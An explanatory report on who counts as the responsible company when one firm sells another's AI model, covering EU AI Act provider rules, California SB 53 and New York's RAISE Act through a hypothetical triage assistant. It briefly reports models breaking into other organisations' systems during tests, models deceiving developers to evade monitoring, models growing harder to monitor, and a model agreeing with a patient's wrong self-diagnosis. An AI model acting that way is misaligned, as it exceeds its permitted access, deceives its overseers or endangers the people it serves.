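# Who Is the Responsible Developer When a Company Sells Another Company's AI

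## How can one company answer for an AI product that another company controls?

Many companies put AI products on the market under their own names without having trained the model inside. Such a company is the *seller*. The company that trained the model, the *model developer*, controls its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. The seller usually has most of the *legal accountability*, meaning that a regulator can fine it or give it orders, or an injured person can sue it. The model developer usually has most of the *technical control*, the practical ability to change how a model behaves by training, filtering, configuring, monitoring or withdrawing it.

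Companies commonly sell AI products that run on another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents, which are products that use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Nearly all of them depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Even a company as large as Apple now runs its voice assistant, Siri, on a custom Gemini model (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). Apple is only a partial example, though, because it keeps far more control than most sellers. It developed the models jointly with Google and runs them on its own devices and servers, according to *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026).

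### Who can change what

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains the model and one or more other companies adapt it for a purpose, typically on cloud infrastructure. An organisation such as a bank then uses the adapted model, and a recipient experiences the result but has no part in producing it. Between the developer and the seller there may be a cloud host, which runs the model on its machines, and a reseller, which sells access to it. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, supplies both the model and the product around it for ChatGPT Agent.

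Normally only the model developer can change the weights and so redo the safety training that teaches a model to refuse some requests and handle others carefully. But some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and alter them, including the effects of safety training. Others let customers *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on examples from their own field. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and computing power and the customer supplies data and expertise.

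Either company can install filters, which are separate programs that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it. The seller mostly controls the system prompt, a standing instruction in ordinary language ("you are a helpful assistant for a travel agency") that the model receives along with whatever the user types. But the seller writes it within limits. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" with the developer's baseline rules at the top, the seller's instructions below them and the user's preferences at the bottom. The parties cannot fully see one another's layers. The effect of a system prompt is also uncertain. A review of 287 papers in the same study found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve, with several papers suggesting that models follow values their developers built in more reliably than values a user writes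 down.

The seller, or its customer, also decides which tools the model can reach, such as a calendar, a patient database or a payment system. Logs belong to whoever runs the relevant servers, so a developer may hold records that the seller never sees, and vice versa. The customer can stop using the product, the seller can take it off the market, and the developer or the host can cut off access to the model, which disables every product built on it.

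HubSpot, for example, makes business software, and its Breeze agents run only on OpenAI's models. Customers configure the agents by filling in prompt templates. Staufer and colleagues call the agent a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither can see into the other's contribution or fully control it. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. Legal scholars call this problem the "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as companies' limited view of the chain beyond their direct contract partners.

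### Four arrangements

**Hired legal manufacturers.** In medical device law, the *legal manufacturer* is the company named on a device and responsible for its compliance, whoever designed or built it. Some firms take on that role for a fee. In its advertisement *Legal Manufacturer EU*, Johner Institute offers to assume "full regulatory responsibility". It prepares the technical documentation, handles audits, deals with the authorities and collects data once the device is on sale, while the client concentrates on product development and sales. ADHOCON acts as contract legal manufacturer for medical software and AI at a constant monthly fee, and also takes responsibility for the insurance, according to Med-Tech News' *ADHOCON receives ISO 13485 for SaMD and AI solutions*.

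**Authorised representatives.** An authorised representative is a company in the EU that a foreign manufacturer or AI provider appoints in writing to carry out specific duties. Its job is much narrower than a legal manufacturer's, since it acts for the maker without becoming the maker. International Associates' *European Authorized Representative*, another vendor's page, similarly describes the British counterpart, the UK Responsible Person, as someone established in the UK who carries out "specified tasks" for a manufacturer abroad.

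**White-labelled products** are made by one company and sold by another under its own brand. British medical device law has long covered this practice, which it calls "virtual manufacturing". Under the UK regulator MHRA's guidance, *Virtual manufacturing of medical devices* (2021, updated 2023), a company that puts its own name and address on someone else's device takes on the manufacturer's full legal responsibilities. The original maker may still redact some proprietary details, including software algorithms, in the file it hands over, provided that the regulator or auditor can get the complete version. The contract must also require the brand owner to get the maker's documented approval before changing anything. So a company may lawfully accept full responsibility for a device whose algorithms it has seen only in part and cannot change without the maker's approval.

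**API resellers.** An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to another's. An API reseller sells access to a model it did not develop, and it need not build a product of its own. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates the *creators* of a model, who build and maintain it, from its *hosts*, who make it available, for instance by API. It also notes that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a "model" is a single trained network or a system of many parts, some programmed by hand. A reseller's customer may therefore not know exactly what it has bought.

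### A triage assistant

These arrangements can combine in one product. Suppose a laboratory outside the EU trains a general-purpose model and offers it through an API. A contractor inside the EU uses the model to build a patient-triage assistant. Patients type in their symptoms, and the assistant advises them to go to hospital, book an appointment or wait. The contractor sells the assistant under a clinic group's brand, and the group's clinics use it with their patients. A hired legal manufacturer signs the compliance papers. The laboratory's representative in the EU receives the regulator's letters about the model.

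| Company | What it signs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (model developer) | API terms with the contractor; the representative's mandate | Weights, safety training, baseline rules, its own filters; it can cut off access |
| Contractor | Contracts with the laboratory, the clinic group and the hired manufacturer | System prompt, the product's filters, connected tools, the product's logs |
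| Clinic group | A contract with the contractor, which licenses its brand | Whether its clinics use the assistant, and which staff check the advice |
| Hired legal manufacturer | The declaration that the device meets the law | Nothing in the software directly; it can demand changes or stop sales |
| Representative | The laboratory's mandate | Nothing; it passes messages on |

If the contractor bought access through a cloud platform instead, there would be one more contract and one more company able to switch the model off, and the patient still would not have signed any of the contracts.

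In the example, it is legally unclear which company is responsible, because the product carries the clinic group's brand but the hired manufacturer signed the declaration. *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells to the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation, says that whoever markets the final device under its own brand is normally both the device's manufacturer and the AI Act's "provider", roughly the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. On that reading, the clinic group may have become the responsible company without meaning to. The British guidance is more flexible. In Great Britain, a company can add its brand to a device with the manufacturer's agreement and remain only a distributor, so long as the label clearly names the manufacturer and the company does not modify the device.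 Whatever the label shows, the clinic group is also a "deployer" under the AI Act, meaning an institution that uses an AI system under its authority, and has duties in that role too.

### Duties, compensation and repair

Suppose the assistant tells a man with chest pain to wait until Monday, and he has a heart attack on Saturday. When people ask who is responsible, they may mean any of three things.

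People who ask who is responsible may mean *who owes the regulatory duties*, which include reporting the incident, producing the technical file and answering the authorities. These duties attach to a legal role, regardless of who caused the error. The MHRA says explicitly that a manufacturer must meet its obligations itself, however much of the production it has contracted out. If the hired firm is validly the manufacturer, it owes these duties.

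They may mean *who pays compensation*. That is a question of liability law, and the answer may be a different company. The man has no contract with the laboratory or the contractor. Those two may have agreed which of them will bear a loss, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a contract settles matters only between the companies, not with the person harmed. A company may also be *judgment-proof*, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, and then a court order against it will not do the patient much good.

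Or they may mean *who can fix the fault*, which depends on what went wrong. If the contractor's system prompt never mentioned chest pain, the contractor can correct that in an afternoon. But suppose the man suggested it was only indigestion, and the model agreed because it tends to agree with users. The contractor can and should add a warning or a filter for chest pain, but the tendency will show up again with some other symptom, and only the laboratory can train it out.

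An offer to take "full regulatory responsibility" concerns the duties. Insurance may help with compensation. Neither gives anyone the ability to retrain the model.

### Alignment work, and who has a reason to pay for it

*Alignment work* is research and training meant to make a model pursue intended goals honestly and safely. One example is training a model not to just tell people what they want to hear. A filter, by contrast, blocks certain outputs in one product without changing the model.

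Most alignment work happens before any particular product exists, so most of the model's behavior is already set by the time the contractor opens its account with the laboratory. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how some developers train a model on a written specification of permitted conduct and teach it to reason over that text before it answers. According to Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the developer usually aligns the model first, and its customers may then train it further on their own private data. The developer's share of the work benefits every customer, while a customer's share benefits only that customer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also argues that the developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than many downstream companies can by each building an overlapping safeguard.

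Downstream companies still matter, partly because they can cause harm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company that modifies another's model can weaken its safety features, even by accident, and may lack the access it needs to notice this. The original developer cannot foresee every modification.

Because of this timing, if the law directs fines and lawsuits at the seller, or at a firm the seller has hired, the companies with a reason to pay for alignment work cannot do it. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto their users, which can undermine it when responsibility is "decoupled from practical control". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that where several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them without exposure encourages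 that party to spend too little on prevention. A human employee who causes an accident usually learns from the consequences, but *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that a deployed model is not systematically retrained on the legal consequences of what it did. Somebody has to decide to retrain it, and in the triage case the company that pays the fine cannot make that decision.

The opposing view is that the market passes the cost back to the laboratory. A contractor that expects to pay for accidents will pay more for a safer model, demand warranties and a promise of reimbursement from the laboratory, or go to a competitor. The laboratory then does alignment work to keep its customers, even if no court can hold it liable. A formal model by Tsoy supports this view. In it, the developer bears no accident costs but still invests in safety so it can charge higher fees, though it may invest less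 than would be best for the industry as a whole. Contractors can credibly threaten to leave in part of the market, since nine of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues explicitly let customers choose among models from different developers.

Whether this works depends on what buyers can see and who bears the losses. The contractor has some information, because the large model developers publish more about safety than anyone else in the index. The clinic group has much less, since 25 of the 30 agents came with no published internal safety results. The losses may also fall first on a company that doesn't deal with the laboratory. In the triage case, the hired manufacturer has no contract with the laboratory. It can object only to the contractor, by raising its fee or refusing to sign, and the contractor may be one small customer among the laboratory's thousands. The price mechanism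 is least convincing for rare and very large accidents, which Tsoy leaves out of the model. A contractor that could never pay for such an accident has little reason to pay extra to avoid it.

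## Who is the provider under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the *provider*, so the company responsible for an AI product in the EU is usually its provider. A single product can have two providers, because the Act treats the finished product, called an *AI system*, separately from the *general-purpose AI model* inside it. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many systems. The seller is usually the provider of the system, and the model developer is usually the provider of the model.

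The duties are heaviest for *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a safety law in Annex I, such as medical device law, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

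### The name on the product

Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and then markets it under their own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A company can meet the development condition by ordering the work, even if it employs no engineers. The name condition has no such alternative, so a developer whose name never reaches the market is not the provider, however much of the work it did.

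According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this definition makes company A the provider if it has company B build a model and then puts that model on the market. B does not owe a provider's duties, even if it chose the data, did the safety training, and employs the only people who know how to repeat that training. A is also the provider if it builds a model and uploads it to a repository that someone else runs. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

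Identifying the provider by the name on the system makes sense because the duties for a high-risk system depend on its purpose, which the company marketing it decides. A laboratory selling access to a general model may not know that one customer uses it to sort patients. A regulator can also read a name off a label, whereas working out who wrote which part of a modern software product could take months.

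But the same rule can make a company responsible for work it cannot inspect. For example, Article 10 requires the data used to train a high-risk system to meet quality criteria. A clinic group that is the provider of such a system must answer for that data even if a laboratory collected it years earlier for other purposes.

The words "has developed" fit a product made to order better than a finished product that a company buys and puts its logo on, since nobody developed the finished product on that company's behalf. Article 25 deals with the finished product.

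### Taking over someone else's system

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online version of the provision as amended in July 2026, sets out three ways a distributor, importer, user or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way for a company to become the provider is to rebrand another company's system. Mishcon de Reya's *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* (2026) gives the example of a financial firm with no AI developers that takes a credit-scoring tool already on the EU market and offers it under its own logo. The firm becomes the provider, even if the original company did all the rebranding work. It must run a quality management system, keep the technical documentation, have the tool's conformity assessed, and monitor the tool and report incidents once it is in use. If the firm fails to meet these obligations, the authorities can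 order it to correct or withdraw the tool and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. The same is true if it gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer might do this by setting a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

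Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls a company in this position an "accidental provider". The law firm finds little guidance on whether merely using a system for a new high-risk task changes the system's purpose. If it does, a few employees could make their company a provider without anyone deciding that it should become one. The firm also sees "a degree of legal fiction" in the arrangement, because many of a provider's duties presuppose knowledge or control that a user does not have.

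Article 25 makes a company a provider only if the system is high-risk, so a shop can put its name on a finished customer-service chatbot without becoming a provider under that article. The shop could still be a provider under Article 3(3) if it had the chatbot built for it.

### Product manufacturers, and what a contract can change

Article 25(3) covers AI systems that are safety components of products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as AI software in an infusion pump that stops a dangerous dose. The pump's manufacturer is the provider of that software if the software goes on sale with the pump under the manufacturer's name, or enters service under that name later, perhaps as an update. Software that is itself the medical device, like the triage assistant, is not a component of another product, so its provider depends on Article 3(3) and the rebranding rule.

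The rebranding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". Lawyers disagree about what this means. Slaughter and May says a company adding its name takes over as provider unless a contract assigns the provider's responsibilities elsewhere, but Mishcon de Reya says a brand owner that tries to hand the duties back by contract remains liable for them under the Act.

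Both readings have some support. The clause appears only in the rebranding rule. If it merely confirmed that companies may divide the work and costs between themselves, its absence from the rules on modification and changed purpose, where companies may do the same, would be hard to explain. On the other hand, lawyers ordinarily use "without prejudice to" to mean that a rule leaves something unchanged, and a contract between two companies does not normally bind a regulator. The permissive reading would also require an authority to study private contracts to find out whom to fine.

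Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point, and a cautious brand owner would plan on the strict reading. Under that reading, the companies can still agree by contract who runs the tests, writes the documentation and pays for the work. Under either reading, a company cannot use this clause to avoid becoming the provider if it has substantially modified a system or changed its purpose.

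### What the first provider and the suppliers owe

When a new company becomes the provider, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but must still cooperate closely with the new one. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, this cooperation includes supplying enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, for instance for testing.

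Disclosing failure modes matters most for alignment. If a company has measured how often its chatbot gives in to users who are wrong, it has to share the result with its successor. But the duty covers only known failures, so a company that tests less has less to disclose.

There is also a way out. The first provider owes none of this cooperation if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. That can only help a company whose system was not high-risk to begin with, so the seller of the credit-scoring tool could not use it. For the maker of a general chatbot, though, it costs one line in the terms of use. A customer that ignores the line becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has no right under Article 25(2) to documents or test access. (The drafting is odd here. Read literally, the opt-out switches off the whole paragraph, including the sentence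 that releases the first provider. The rest of the opt-out mentions only the duty to cooperate, so lawmakers probably did not intend that.)

The Omnibus extended Article 25(4), which covers suppliers, to companies that supply AI models. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must now make a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Article 25(4) has no opt-out for a supplier that rules out high-risk use, although the supplier can still refuse to supply the customer.

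Publishing a model for free does not remove the duty either, because Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components but not general-purpose AI models. It is unclear how a developer that has published its weights could make an agreement with every company that downloads them, unless the licence itself counts as one.

The Omnibus also made breaches of these two paragraphs punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Once the rules apply, a laboratory can be fined for not giving a customer the information it needs, even though the customer is the provider of the product.

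This brings legal accountability a little closer to technical control, but the seller mostly gets information and access. Article 25 does not expressly require a supplier to retrain a faulty model. A large customer might negotiate a promise to retrain as part of the "other assistance", while a small one will probably get the laboratory's standard terms. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, which could help smaller buyers.

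### Who is the provider of the model?

Article 25(1) covers AI systems, and no matching rule makes a seller the provider of a *model* when it puts its brand on the product. For models, the main reference is the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

Usually, a laboratory makes its model available to a company in the EU, and that company builds a product with it. The European Commission treats the laboratory as the provider of the model and the other company as the possible provider of the system. *Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether through an API, a cloud service, a download or a chatbot on a website. The laboratory can be anywhere, since the Act covers providers "established or located within the Union or in a third country", as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text.

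Suppose a laboratory in California supplies its model to a company in Singapore, which builds a product with it and sells the product in Germany. Even though the laboratory has never dealt with anyone in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the product is, and the laboratory is still the model's provider.

The one exception is when the laboratory has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. The company in Singapore then becomes the provider of the model as well as of the system, and has to document how the model was trained even though it did not train it. If the model is among the most advanced, the company would on the face of it also have to evaluate the model, reduce its large-scale risks and protect it from theft, even if the weights are stored only in California.

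This is the widest gap between accountability and control in the guidelines. Without the exception, a developer could refuse to follow EU rules while its model reached EU users through other companies, and no company would answer for the model. The exception may also put some pressure on developers, since few sellers will want to take on those duties, and a developer that excludes the EU loses their business. The guidelines do not explain what counts as a clear exclusion. Presumably a laboratory that itself sells access to EU customers cannot rely on one.

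### Modifying a model: the one-third threshold

A company that fine-tunes a model could in principle become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission thinks this should happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses the computing power spent on training, which it counts in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The modifier becomes a provider if

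(compute used for the modification) > ⅓ × (compute used to train the original model).

For a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the size, so to reach the threshold the modifier would have to train the model on about a third as much data as the laboratory used.

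Very few companies come close to the threshold. Suppose the laboratory trained the model on ten trillion words and a contractor fine-tunes it on ten million words of triage conversations. With a millionth of the data, fine-tuning takes about 3×10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/300,000 of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

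If a modifier does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴, for models with *systemic risk*, a class that covers the most advanced models, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²², for other general-purpose models. Oddly, a company that modifies the model in the example with 5×10²⁴ operations becomes a provider only if it cannot find out or estimate the original figure.

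The more serious problem is that compute is a poor measure of safety, so counting it misses the accidental damage to safety features that Williams and colleagues warned about. The guidelines leave some room to act in such a case, because they call the threshold only "indicative" and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The European Commission is less flexible in its published answers to common questions, where it tells companies that they become providers "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. A company that used little compute to strip out a model's safeguards could cite that answer to argue that it had not become the model's provider. It might still be the provider of a system built on the altered model, but the model itself would have no provider.

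A company that crosses the threshold generally has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

All this assumes that the customer modifies the model, which is not always clear. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, it sends in the examples, but the laboratory runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The Commission rarely addresses technical control directly, but in footnote 12 of the guidelines it suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. Two companies could therefore train the same model on the same examples and have different roles, because one used the laboratory's API and the other downloaded the weights.

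### Duties that stay with the model developer

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties.

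Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and these models get no open-source exemption. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect both the model and the machines it runs on.

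These duties last as long as the model is in use, including inside another company's product. A laboratory still has them when it sells through a clinic group, a contractor or a hired manufacturer. Apart from the EU exclusion and very large modifications, they stay with the company that can retrain the model. Article 55 is also the closest the Act comes to requiring alignment work, since training a model to behave differently is one way to reduce the risks the article covers.

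It does not cover every fault, though. A *systemic risk* comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or effects on things like public health and security. The triage assistant's mistake about one man's chest pain is probably not a systemic risk. The same tendency to agree with users might be one in a model used in thousands of health products, but each seller sees only its own cases, so somebody would first have to connect them.

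The compute presumption can also miss capable models. Slaughter and May gives the example of a "student" model that learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". The student may acquire many of the teacher's abilities, but under the guidelines the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. A developer could therefore sell the student without being subject to the Article 55 duties, unless the Commission designated it.

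### The triage assistant

The roles in the running example come out roughly as follows, assuming that the assistant is high-risk.

| Company | Likely role under the AI Act | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of the model, and a supplier under Article 25(4) | A clear exclusion of the EU, which would not fit its sales to an EU contractor |
| Contractor | Supplier to the provider of the system | If it first sold the assistant under its own name, it is a former provider |
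| Clinic group | Provider of the system, and also its deployer | Another company's name on the product, or a contract, if the permissive reading is right |
| Hired legal manufacturer | Uncertain | It is the provider if the assistant reaches the market under its name |
| Representative | Not a provider; it acts for the laboratory under a mandate | Nothing in the example |

The clinic group is the most likely provider. If it ordered the assistant, it had the system developed and markets it under its own name, like company A in the guidelines. If the contractor was already selling the assistant and the group only added its brand, the rebranding rule gives the same result.

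The assistant's history matters more for the contractor. If the contractor built the assistant to order, it was never the provider, and its main duty under Article 25 is to make a written agreement with the clinic group. If it first sold the assistant under its own name, it must also give the group documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. It could not opt out of these duties, because the assistant was high-risk from the start.

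The hired manufacturer is the hardest to classify. Device law has its own rules on which name counts, but the AI Act has no category for a firm that is paid to take on legal responsibility. The clinic group could argue that its contracts assign the provider's obligations to this firm. If Mishcon de Reya is right, that argument fails, and the group has been paying for a transfer of responsibility that did not cover the AI Act.

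The Omnibus moved machinery law to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Slaughter and May reports that negotiators considered whether to do the same for medical device law, but the final text moved only machinery, so AI medical devices remain under the Act. The Commission must adopt further rules by 2 August 2027 that can limit particular duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 25 is among the provisions it may limit, so the rules on who is the provider of a medical AI system could change before they apply.

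Different authorities would also supervise the model and the triage assistant. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office also supervises AI systems when the same company or group developed both the system and the model, but not when the system is a medical device. A national authority would therefore supervise the triage assistant. It could order the clinic group to withdraw the product, but it would have to go through the AI Office to examine the model. The AI Office can request the laboratory's documentation on the national authority's behalf.

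### What applies now

Article 25 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed it and the other high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The triage assistant may fall under both, since Annex III also covers emergency patient triage. Its provider would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The Omnibus does not specify whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a design change to the product. If it does, a laboratory could bring a customer's older product under the Act through an update the customer did not request.

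The Commission also has to write guidelines on how Article 25 works in practice, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for them. In September 2026 Slaughter and May wrote that the technical standards and further guidance on the high-risk duties were "still nowhere to be seen". Until the guidelines appear, companies must draft contracts without official guidance on how far a contract can reallocate duties or how much help the first provider must give.

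Model developers' duties, by contrast, began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent model providers formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The regulatory news service MLex reported that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's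 first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

The requests came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during security tests over the summer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission put these questions about the models'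 behaviour to the companies that can change that behaviour.

The answers may be hard to check. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

Companies further down the chain can supply some of the missing information. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, says the AI Office has opened a channel for them to complain if a model's provider neglects its duties under Articles 53 to 55. A contractor that cannot get proper documentation from a laboratory can therefore already complain to the AI Office, well before Article 25 applies. Supervision of the products is further behind. According to the same report, by March 2026, seven months after the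 deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national contact point would handle market surveillance.

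## How do laws outside the EU choose the responsible company?

Under the EU AI Act, the company whose name is on a product is usually responsible for it. Other laws use different criteria, such as who trained the model, who licensed it to whom, or who can prove they can control the product. For the triage assistant, these criteria make different companies responsible.

### The company that trained the model

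The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which covers the most advanced models and took effect on 1 January 2026, puts the duties on the *frontier developer*, defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

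In the triage case, only the laboratory can meet this definition, even though the assistant carries the clinic group's brand and the hired manufacturer signed the declaration. Even if the laboratory sells only to other businesses, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions before making the model available to any third party, including one that will combine it with other software. If the laboratory and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments.

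But SB 53 applies only if the model is large enough. A model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for a frontier model. If the assistant ran on such a model, no company in the chain would have any duties under SB 53.

The law also doesn't cover most of what could go wrong with the assistant. A *catastrophic risk* has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Telling a man with chest pain to wait until Monday is not on the list, so it wouldn't count even if the assistant told sixty men the same thing.

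SB 53 directly covers one alignment failure, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring. The developer must report the episode to the state within 15 days if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This puts the duty on the company best placed to notice the behaviour and train it away.

The law is less clear about companies that modify a frontier model. The operations that count towards 10²⁶ include the original training run and any later fine-tuning. On its own, this rule would make the contractor a frontier developer as soon as it fine-tuned a frontier model, because the total would already exceed 10²⁶. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only a company's own computing counts. On that reading,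 the law covers almost nobody who modifies a model.

That matters more because small modifications can have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others of techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable while using far fewer than 10²⁶ operations of its own.

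New York's law has almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

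The amendments brought New York's law close to California's, mostly by weakening the original bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the loss of a ban on deployment perhaps the most significant change. The legislature had voted to prohibit developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law now mainly requires developers to publish and report. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if it fails to publish or report as required, makes misleading statements, or breaks its own framework. The training test identifies the right company, but how much alignment work that company must do depends largely on what it has promised, so a company with an undemanding framework can comply easily.

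New York's law also expressly allows a large developer to argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's law does not include this provision. Under New York's law, the developer could argue, for example, that a contractor's careless system prompt caused the harm, but it would still have to file its own reports.

Those reports may not contain much if the contractor changed the model, because the company that trained a model may not know what a customer did to it. In her signing statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its knowledge. The amending bill contains no such sentence.

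Both laws also face federal opposition. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a White House executive order that seeks to discourage state AI laws through a litigation task force and funding restrictions. The order does not offer an alternative definition of the developer. The Forum thinks New York's law might survive a constitutional challenge more easily, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

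### When a model changes hands

If the laboratory sells its model outright, including the weights, and keeps no copy, it is still the company that trained the model, but only the buyer can retrain it.

An early New York State Senate version of the bill made the buyer the responsible "large developer" if it received full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and the seller kept none of them. The clause was still in the bill when the legislature sent it to the governor, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

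The clause applied only to a complete sale of rights, so it would not have affected the triage assistant. A laboratory keeps its rights when it sells access through an API or lets a customer sell the result under another brand. The clause matched technical control fairly well, since a buyer with all the rights can normally change the model as it likes. But the buyer did not have to be competent or solvent, so a laboratory could have passed an old model, and every duty attached to it, to a company with three employees and no money.

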